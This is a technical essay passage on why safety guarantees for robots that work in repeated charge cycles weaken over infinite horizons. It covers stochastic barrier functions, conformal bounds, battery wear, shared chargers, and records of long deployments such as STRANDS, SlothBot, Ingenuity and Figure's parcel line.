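The proof uses the same compactness argument as the earlier one for shrinking sets. If no such absorbing set exists, then for some m, the robot has a chance of failing within m steps from every state. The best chance of surviving m steps is therefore a number ρ below 1, and the chance of surviving n steps is at most ρ^⌊n/m⌋. For example, if the best chance of surviving 100 steps is 90%, the chance of surviving 1,000 is at most 35%.

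An absorbing set is the counterpart of an invariant set for a system with noise, and it is no easier to find. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) reports that the literature had no computational method for finding one in a continuous system.

Even a correct proof that some policy keeps a robot safe forever may not hold if the model is slightly wrong. Tkachev and Abate take a process that is safe forever from some states and, with a small chance δ at each step, replace its next state with a random one that may be unsafe. This barely changes the one-step probabilities, but it reduces the chance of staying safe forever from 1 to 0. If δ is one in a billion, the robot takes ten steps per second and every such jump is fatal, the robot lasts about three years on average, which may be enough for a designer even though it isn't safety forever.

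Some systems carry risk at every step and still have a good chance of lasting forever. Suppose a robot's deviation from its resting state is multiplied at each step by either 0.5 or 1.4, with equal probability. The average factor is 0.95, so the expected deviation never rises. By Doob's inequality, a deviation that starts at 0.1 then has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses functions whose expected value never rises to bound the safety of systems controlled by neural networks over infinite time. In the example, the chance of failure at each step falls fast enough to keep the total risk low because the noise shrinks as the robot settles. A robot that leaves its charger to work in every cycle never settles, so it faces the full noise again on each trip.

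### Walking machines that eventually fall

In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) apply a term from physics to robots walking on uneven ground. A *metastable* system stays near one kind of behaviour for a long time but is certain to leave it eventually. Byl and Tedrake measure a walker by its mean number of steps before it fails.

Their simplest model is a rimless wheel, which rolls downhill on eight spokes. On a constant slope of 8 degrees, it rolls forever. When the slope varies randomly at each step with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel eventually lacks the speed to get over the next spoke, after about 643,600 steps on average. Each step roughly halves the influence of the wheel's starting speed, so the chance of failure soon becomes nearly constant, at about 1.6 in a million per step. Most failures come suddenly, from ordinary speeds, so a monitor that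 waited for the wheel to slow down would give little warning.

Byl and Tedrake limit the random part of the slope to 10 degrees either side of the average, but the wheel still fails. Bounding the noise prevents failure only if the machine can withstand every disturbance within the bound.

The mean life depends strongly on the roughness of the ground. A passive two-legged walker on an average slope of 4 degrees lasted 180,000 steps when the standard deviation was 0.5 degrees. At 1.0 degrees, it lasted 390 steps according to one caption in the paper and about 20 according to another. Information about the ground also made a large difference for a walker with a motor at the hip:

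| Standard deviation of step height | Mean life knowing only the statistics | Mean life knowing the next step's height |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | about 10,000 steps | more than a billion steps |
| 1 cm | 76 steps | 12,000 steps |

If a working cycle took 1,000 steps, a robot with a mean life of 12,000 steps would have about an 8% chance of falling in each cycle. These figures come from simulations on a grid, and interpolating between grid points adds some noise, so they are better treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

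In another simulation, the ground was a known 7-metre stretch that repeated endlessly. On the harder versions, the walker settled into a fixed pattern of footsteps and could walk forever. Because nothing was random, each repetition of the pattern ended in the same state it started in, which satisfies the return condition.

### Barrier functions under noise

An ordinary control barrier function limits how fast h may fall at every instant. Noise makes h jitter, so a natural extension limits only its average rate of change. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed that if this average never drops below −h, the robot stays safe forever with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved this with a simple counterexample.

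Their example is a point that moves along a line by Brownian motion, which is pure random jitter. Its position is h, and it is safe when h is zero or above. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is more than −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But a point that starts at 1, with jitter of standard size, has a 32% chance of crossing zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100, and it is certain to cross eventually.

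The faulty proof divides time into intervals between crossings of a chosen level and shows that the point is safe in each interval. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any length of time, however short. Even infinitely many of the proof's intervals therefore don't extend past that moment, so the proof doesn't establish safety after it. For the same reason, the robot without brakes could complete infinitely many safe moves and still go over the cliff.

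So and colleagues also derive a condition that does guarantee safety with probability 1. If σ is the strength of the noise in h, the average rate of change must be at least

σ²/h − h²α(h).

Near the edge, the first term dominates and grows without limit, which real motors can't match. Suppose noise alone would spread the robot's position by 1 centimetre in a second. The robot must then retreat at an average of 10 centimetres per second when it is 1 millimetre from the edge, and at 10 metres per second when it is a hundredth of a millimetre away. Even with unlimited force, the push must grow fast enough as the robot nears the edge. With σ = 1, a push of 1/(2h) reduces the chance of reaching the edge to zero, but a push of 1/√h does not.

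Much of the later work therefore bounds the chance of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) derives such bounds for barrier functions in discrete time and notes that a constant risk at every step rules out a guarantee over an infinite horizon. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) extends the approach to robots that must estimate their own state. In its bound, a larger starting margin reduces part of the risk exponentially, while a longer horizon increases it.

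A bound of this kind can give the chance p for one cycle, but only if it also covers the robot's return to the start set. The designer also needs to know how the noise is distributed, but often doesn't.

### Conformal guarantees over repeated trips

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors directly, so it doesn't require knowing the distribution. Suppose a robot has recorded how much more energy than predicted it used on each of 999 trips, and takes the largest excess as its reserve. If the next trip is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 trips are equally likely, it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the reserve, so the reserve is enough with at least 99.9% probability.

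That figure applies to one trip. The reserve is enough for m further trips if the largest excess across all 999 + m trips falls among the first 999, which has a probability of 999/(999 + m). This is 50% for 1,000 further trips and 10% for 9,000. For a 99% chance that the reserve is enough for the next 1,000 trips, the robot would need records of 99,000 past trips.

The 50% is higher than the 37% for a constant chance of 0.001 because all the trips share one reserve. Robots that happen to have recorded a very bad trip are well protected for a long time, while those that have been lucky so far are more exposed. For a related guarantee, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) distinguishes the usual conformal probability, which is an average over all the records a robot might have collected, from the probability for one particular set of records,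 which varies according to a Beta distribution.

Each successful trip is some evidence that the reserve is generous, so the chance of failure falls as the robot continues. The chance is 1/(999 + k) on the kth further trip. For large k, this shrinks at the same rate as 1/k, so the chances add up to infinity over endless trips. A long record of success under unchanged conditions therefore lowers the chance of failure on the next trip, but too slowly to give the robot any chance of lasting forever.

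Some recent methods cover a whole mission at once. For linear systems, *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves recursive feasibility and keeps the system within its constraints, with a chosen probability, throughout a fixed-length task. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses surroundings that differ from those in the calibration data, but its guarantee assumes that the controller finds a permitted plan at every step. If each mission has a 5% chance of failure, the probability that ten independent missions all succeed is about 60%.

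Other methods adjust their margins during operation to limit the average rate of errors. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), a learned function scores how safe each state is, and the method limits the long-run share of the task controller's steps on which this score falls below a threshold. With a limit of 0.001 and ten steps per second, it permits an average of one violation every 100 seconds for as long as the robot runs. A violation need not be an accident, since the threshold includes a margin. *When World Models Lie* (2026) similarly bounds the fraction of steps in a trajectory on which the prediction error exceeds its allowance. Neither bound controls when the bad steps occur, so a robot could satisfy either one for months and still have twenty bad steps in a row next to a staircase.

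*Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) gives an explicit bound on how risk grows with repeated updates. If every update has a failure chance of at most p, whatever happened before, the chance of any failure in T updates is at most T times p, even if the updates aren't independent. At ten updates per second and p = 0.001, this bound reaches 100% after 100 seconds. To guarantee a 99% chance of no failure over a day, p would have to be about 0.00000001, and calibrating such a small chance from recorded errors alone would take at least 86 million of them. For safety over an infinite horizon, the paper suggests adding a deterministic robust backup, which would again require a known limit on the disturbances.

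## Conditions that hold for one cycle and fail over hundreds

A robot can also fail without any bad luck if each cycle uses up a little of something that the charger doesn't restore. Every cycle can go as planned until too little is left for the next one. Neither a test of a single cycle nor a proof that covers only charge and position will reveal this.

### A battery that holds less each time

In the simulation by Ohnishi and colleagues, every charge brings a robot's battery back to 0.92, but real batteries lose capacity with use. If the maximum charge fell by 0.0005 per cycle (an invented figure), it would reach 0.65 after 540 cycles. That is the edge of the start set for a robot at its charger, and the robot could no longer leave under its guarantee.

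The robot becomes less useful long before that. The table uses the same assumptions as before: the robot drives straight out, ρ rises by 0.01 per time unit, and the battery drains at the worst-case rate.

| Cycles completed | Charge on departure | Time before it must turn back | ρ at the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 13.5 | 0.135 |
| 140 | 0.85 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| 270 | 0.785 | 6.8 | 0.068 |
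| 400 | 0.72 | 3.5 | 0.035 |
| 540 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

A work site with a ρ of 0.10 is out of reach after about 140 cycles.

None of this makes the robot unsafe. B depends on the stored energy, so the robot turns back earlier as its battery fades, and it stays at the charger when no trip is possible. But the simulation's charging rule would end the work much sooner. The rule releases the robot when its charge reaches 0.92, so a robot whose battery can only reach 0.9195 would complete one cycle and then stay at the charger permanently. A designer can avoid this by releasing the robot when its charge stops rising, as long as the robot is then in the start set.

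Capacity fade becomes dangerous if the battery gauge doesn't show it. A gauge may show charge as a percentage of the battery's present capacity, so even an old battery reads 100% after a full charge. In the track example, once the battery has lost a fifth of its capacity, the reading on such a gauge falls by 0.125 percentage points per second instead of 0.1. The robot turns for home at 400 metres with 60% charge, where h is zero, but arrives with 10% instead of 20%. An ordinary barrier function fails in the same way because it also depends on the assumed drain.

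### What the charger doesn't reset

The theorem on the return condition is still correct for a robot that wears out. It requires the robot to return to the start set in every variable that affects safety, including wear. Let w be the accumulated wear, so that a state consists of position, charge and w. Suppose each trip raises w by at least some fixed amount, and the robot can't make a safe trip once w passes a limit. Then the robot can make only finitely many safe trips, whatever start set the designer chooses. It can stay safe forever only by parking, and only if parking causes no wear.

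The robot could work indefinitely if the wear per cycle shrank fast enough. If the loss in cycle k were 0.0005/k² of charge, the total loss would never exceed about 0.0008. Replacing the battery is a more realistic remedy, and it brings w back down. Replacements form a longer cycle around the short ones, whose return condition is that each new battery arrives before w reaches its limit. The robot in the table needs a new battery at least every 140 cycles to keep the site at 0.10 within reach.

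Docking at a charger can correct a robot's position estimate as well as recharge its battery. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge et al., 2016) describes service robots that worked for weeks in offices and a care home. Whenever a robot docked, its software reset its estimated position to the known position of the charger, so the error could grow only during a single outing. A designer could list every quantity that changes during a cycle and identify what restores it. Some changes, such as tyre wear and dust on a camera lens, would need a remedy other than docking.

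### Sharing a charger

The six simulated robots each had a charger of their own. Suppose instead that n robots share one, and that each charges for a time t_c and then stays away for t_a. During one full cycle, every robot has to use the charger once, so

n·t_c ≤ t_c + t_a.

If the robots on the track leave the charger at 80% battery, stay away for 400 seconds and recharge at 0.5 percentage points per second, each needs the charger for 80 seconds of every 480, so one charger can serve at most six robots. Drones that fly for 20 minutes and charge for an hour can't share a charger, because one charger can support at most 1.33 of them.

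Meeting this limit is necessary but not sufficient. If six track robots leave together, they return together, each with 40% charge. The first charges for 80 seconds. By then the second has dropped to 32% and needs 96 seconds. The third starts charging at 22.4% and needs 115 seconds, during which the fourth falls below 20%. Staggering the departures by 80 seconds would let all six charge in turn, but with no time to spare. If worn contacts made the charger 10% slower, it could serve only five.

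The overview in *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) says that when robots outnumber chargers, researchers have changed the robots' routes, placed the chargers strategically or limited how often robots charge. A queue is simpler, and *Multi-Agent Coverage Control with Energy Depletion and Repletion* (2018) considers two rules for one. Under "first request, first served", a robot times its arrival for when the previous robot finishes charging. Under "shortest distance first", a nearer robot can go ahead of a farther one that asked earlier, and the farther robot arrives after it. The farther robot needs enough energy in reserve to cover that delay, and possibly several delays if more robots go ahead of it.

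### Giving each robot a different minimum

*Multi-robot energy autonomy with wind and constrained resources* (Fouad and Beltrame, 2021) coordinates robots by adjusting the minimum charge each must have left when it reaches the charger. A robot with a higher minimum has to return sooner. Each robot estimates its arrival time from its charge, its minimum and its average consumption, and shares the estimate with the others. A barrier function then adjusts the minimums to keep any two arrivals at least a chosen time apart.

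They also derive a sufficient condition on that gap for n identical robots. If the battery drains at a constant rate, the condition simplifies to

gap ≤ (1 + r)R / (1 + (2 + r)(n − 1)),

where R is the time a full battery takes to drain to the lowest permitted minimum, and r is the drain rate divided by the charging rate. For track robots that charge to 100% and may return with as little as 20%, R is 800 seconds and r is 0.2.

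| Robots sharing the charger | Largest gap between arrivals |
|---|---|
| 2 | 300 s |
| 3 | 178 s |
| 4 | 126 s |
| 5 | 98 s |
| 6 | 80 s |

Fouad and Beltrame require the gap to be at least half the time of a full recharge, here 80 seconds. Six robots just meet this requirement, and simple counting gives the same limit. The two limits always agree when the drain is constant.

However, the condition separates only the arrivals, and the charger may still be occupied when the next robot comes. With six robots, the minima are 60%, 52%, 44%, down to 20%. The robot with the 60% minimum arrives after 400 seconds and charges for 80. The second robot then arrives with 52% and needs 96 seconds, but the third arrives 80 seconds after the second. To rule out any overlap, the gap between arrivals has to be as long as a full recharge, 160 seconds, and the condition then allows only three robots.

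The condition comes from a single round of charging in which all robots are identical, can all communicate and charge faster than they drain. Fouad and Beltrame mention battery swapping and high-power wireless charging as ways to make charging fast enough. Over hundreds of rounds, some batteries will age faster than others, so the robots will no longer be identical. Protecting the battery can also conflict with keeping arrivals apart, because a robot may need to lower its minimum battery level to avoid arriving too close to another when that level is already the lowest permitted. The algorithm then protects the battery and lets the gap between arrivals shrink.

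### Sending the neediest robot first

Naveed, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *meSch*, schedule drones that share one charger, which may itself be a moving rover. At regular intervals, each drone plans to continue its work for 2 seconds and then fly to the charger. A central computer sorts the drones by remaining flight time. If the neediest drone is number 0, drone number k must have more flight time left than

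T_R + T_E + k·T_δ,

where T_R is the time it takes to reach the charger, T_E is the interval between checks, and T_δ is the time a drone needs to charge and get out of the way. If any drone fails this check, the neediest one follows its last accepted plan to the charger while the others continue. If all of them pass, the computer checks that each has enough energy for its new plan.

Naveed and colleagues prove that the conditions on energy and on the gap between visits hold for all time if they hold at the start, provided that the computer can always find a route to the charger and the drones can land on it. The proof uses the same induction used for backup policies, with the queue added.

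The printed proof doesn't discuss how a recharged drone rejoins the queue. The drone will usually have the most flight time left and take the last place, so a full charge has to last longer than T_R + T_E + (n − 1)T_δ. With the values from the hardware tests (18, 1.5 and 15 seconds), this comes to about 65 seconds for four drones and 605 for forty. If forty drones could each fly for 11 minutes when new, the requirement would hold for the first few hundred cycles but fail once they had lost about 8% of their battery capacity.

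In a simulation with four drones, the method produced eight charging visits without an overlap, and no drone ran too low on energy. An earlier planner that didn't coordinate the drones twice brought them back at the same time. A version that checked only the gaps produced no overlaps but violated the energy minimum four times.

These tests fall far short of hundreds of real cycles. The real flights lasted 150 seconds, and Naveed and colleagues treat recharging as instantaneous, apart from 15 seconds to clear the charger. They also assume that the rover never needs recharging, although they have in mind a vehicle whose battery lasts a few hours. When the rover moves, the drones' reserve covers a 95% confidence region for its position, which leaves a small chance of a shortfall on every landing. Losing a drone makes the schedule easier to meet, but if the central computer fails, two drones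 could arrive at the charger at once.

### A robot that never leaves its charger

A robot that stays on a working charger meets the return condition without doing any work. It also avoids most wear.

Robots can sit idle even when their controllers command them to do the task. In a *deadlock*, the safety constraints block the desired command and the robot stops indefinitely. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar, so the desired command points at the pillar. The constraints allow sideways motion, but that would be further from the desired command than stopping, so the quadratic program stops the robot in front of the pillar. When its battery runs low, the energy constraint sends it home to recharge. It then drives back to the pillar and stops again, meeting the return condition on every cycle.

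A robot can also keep moving without getting anything done. If the track robot's work is at 450 metres, beyond its 400-metre range, it can drive out, turn back and recharge indefinitely without ever reaching the site.

The controllers from the robot ecology programme don't prevent this. Their penalty for relaxing the task doesn't grow with the time the robot has been stuck, so it never forces the robot to resume the task.

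To ensure that the robot keeps doing its work, a designer has to add that work to the return condition. Let G be a *work set*, for example all states in which the robot is at the site it monitors. The stronger condition requires that from every state in C, some control signal keeps the robot in O, takes it through G and brings it back to C within T. The earlier proof still applies, and the robot now visits G on every leg.

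Suppose C contains the states in which the robot is at its charger with at least 80% charge, and the site is 200 metres away. The robot drives out and back in 400 seconds and recharges in 80, so it can visit the site every eight minutes. The trip requires only 60% charge on departure. Once the battery has faded to 60% of its original capacity, a full charge is just enough for the trip. If it fades further, the robot can still stay safe at its charger, but it no longer meets the stronger condition. A designer who tracks this condition can predict when the robot will stop being useful and replace the battery before then.

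The stronger condition establishes only that a working leg exists. A controller that looks only one instant ahead may still stop at the pillar, so the robot also needs a planner to find a route around it. The clock in van Wijk and colleagues' filter could then enforce visits to G the same way it enforces returns to C.

Fouad warns in his thesis that energy guarantees could restrict robots too much for them to carry out their missions. Hawes and colleagues point out that a system can easily run for a long time if it does nothing, so they also reported the share of its permitted working time that each robot spent on tasks. Over four deployments, that share ranged from 18% to 54%.

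### The record of long deployments

Three long deployments have fairly detailed records: the STRANDS robots, NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, and SlothBot, a solar-powered robot that Egerstedt's group hung from a cable in the Atlanta Botanical Garden. Georgia Tech (2021) described SlothBot's deployment when the team took it down. The last row of the table covers a May 2026 demonstration by the robot maker Figure AI, reported in techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. The evidence for that demonstration is mainly a livestream and the company's own claims.

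| Deployment | Length | Cycles | Human help | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRANDS, longest run | 28 days | probably a few dozen charges | people on site freed stuck robots | motors stopped responding |
| SlothBot | 13 months | several hundred, if it charged on most days | weekly checks, one circuit repair | the team took it down |
| Ingenuity | 33 months | 72 flights, with daily recharging | engineers planned every flight | rotor blades broke |
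| Figure parcel line | 64 hours so far | about 16 to 21 battery shifts | an employee stepped in to label a robot | still running at 64 hours |

The STRANDS robots could run for 12 hours on a charge and dock by themselves. The 28-day run ended when a fault kept commands from having any effect. A barrier function could not have prevented this, because the return condition assumes that a command has the effect the model predicts. The team later fixed the fault with a firmware update.

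Hawes and colleagues report that no run in 2015 ended because a robot had misjudged its energy. A decorator switched one robot off, bugs in the team's own software ended two runs, and faults in other software or hardware ended the remaining four. The team's computer problems that year included USB drivers, power cables and networks. Runs averaged 28 hours in 2014, when the software often crashed or locked up, and about nine days in 2015. The team attributes the improvement to more robust software, so in this project better engineering of ordinary components made runs longer without any new safety guarantee.

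The length of these runs also depended on people nearby. The project counted a run as unbroken unless the system failed beyond recovery or an expert had to step in unasked, so a push from a passer-by didn't end it. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a cut-off disabled the motors and the robot asked for help. People freed robots after these stops 177 times during the 2015 deployments, nearly three times a day. The robots also tried to free themselves from carpets by driving harder, but only 16 of 263 attempts worked. In an empty building, the first request for help would have left a robot away from its charger with its battery draining, which violates the return condition.

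SlothBot's makers had hoped it would run for a few months. It moved only when it had to, travelling slowly along a 100-foot cable to reach sunny spots. Egerstedt said afterwards that it had run for more than a year "on its own", but students brought it down every week for about an hour to check its motors and batteries. In December it shut down and did not restart until a student removed faulty capacitors and rebuilt its circuits. The energy model did not cover this failure, and without the repair the deployment would have ended after about seven months.

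A robot on a cable can fail without falling. Notomista lists fail-safeness among SlothBot's design principles. RaccoonBot, a later robot of this kind, has a mechanism that locks it in place if its electrical power fails (Mendez-Flores, Pourshahidi and Egerstedt, 2025). It can therefore stay in place without a working battery or controller, whereas a drone needs both to hover.

Ingenuity comes closest to the recharging example, because it made short flights and recharged from a solar panel in between. NASA had planned up to five flights. In May 2022, as winter approached and dust reduced the sunlight, recharging no longer restored enough energy for the battery to last through the night. The helicopter's clock reset and it missed its radio contact. Engineers re-established contact and adjusted the heating to save energy, and the flights continued until January 2024. The navigation system estimated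 the helicopter's motion by tracking features on the ground, and on the last flight the smooth sand had too few features to track. The helicopter landed hard and its blades broke. Landing was how it reached a safe resting state, but landing safely required an accurate estimate of its motion.

### Robots that run for days

The robots on Figure's parcel line use Helix-02, a neural network that turns camera images and touch signals into movements. Nobody has published a start set or a safety proof for it, so the evidence for its safety is the run itself. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that Figure planned to run the line for eight hours and continued when no failure occurred. The company later decided to keep going until something broke. The parcels circulated on a closed loop inside Figure's building.

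The line can run for a long time without any one robot completing a long chain. VnEconomy's *Robot hình người tự phân loại 65.000 bưu kiện* reports that each robot handed over after three or four hours, as its battery ran low. With four robots taking turns, 64 hours amount to only four or five shifts each. Figure also says that a robot with a fault can leave for maintenance while another takes its place, so the line can continue after an individual robot's chain has broken. Hawes and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare their robots with the CoBots, four office robots that covered 1,006 kilometres in 3,199 separate runs of about 23 minutes each and couldn't recharge themselves.

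In October 2026, Figure's founder claimed that one of the company's robots had walked on a treadmill for nine days without a break, covering 348 miles in about 1.2 million steps, and was still going. Schock concludes in *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* (2026) that the test shows the robot's joints are durable, but not that it is fit for everyday use. The manufacturer UBTECH says full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours on a battery (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026), so a nine-day walk requires either many recharges or external power. If the robot used external power, the test included no charging cycles and is evidence only about wear.

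UBTECH says its Walker S2 can replace its own battery in about three minutes and so work around the clock. By the counting rule above, about forty robots could share one swapping station if each works for two hours between swaps. Charging would then be the bottleneck. If a battery takes as long to charge as to drain, each robot needs a second battery and a charging slot for it. Over hundreds of cycles, swapping has the advantage that an operator can retire worn batteries one at a time while the robots keep working.

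Robots also stop for reasons unrelated to safety or wear. Figure says its earlier model, Figure 02, worked ten-hour shifts at a BMW factory for more than 1,250 hours, or about 125 shifts. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), the company retired that fleet because maintaining it "no longer makes sense" as the newer fleet grows.

Kunze, Hawes and colleagues (2018) excluded factories and warehouses from their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy*, because operators there typically make long operation easier by keeping the surroundings fully known and largely controlling what changes. The longest uninterrupted runs they found among service robots in ordinary buildings were 28 days in the STRANDS project and 13 days by Willow Garage's robots, while simple ocean gliders had run for 221 days.

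Opportunity, a solar-powered rover, has the longest record in the survey. It operated on Mars for more than 5,000 days, with scientists on Earth refining its schedule daily. NASA lost contact with it in June 2018, when a dust storm blocked the sunlight it needed to recharge.
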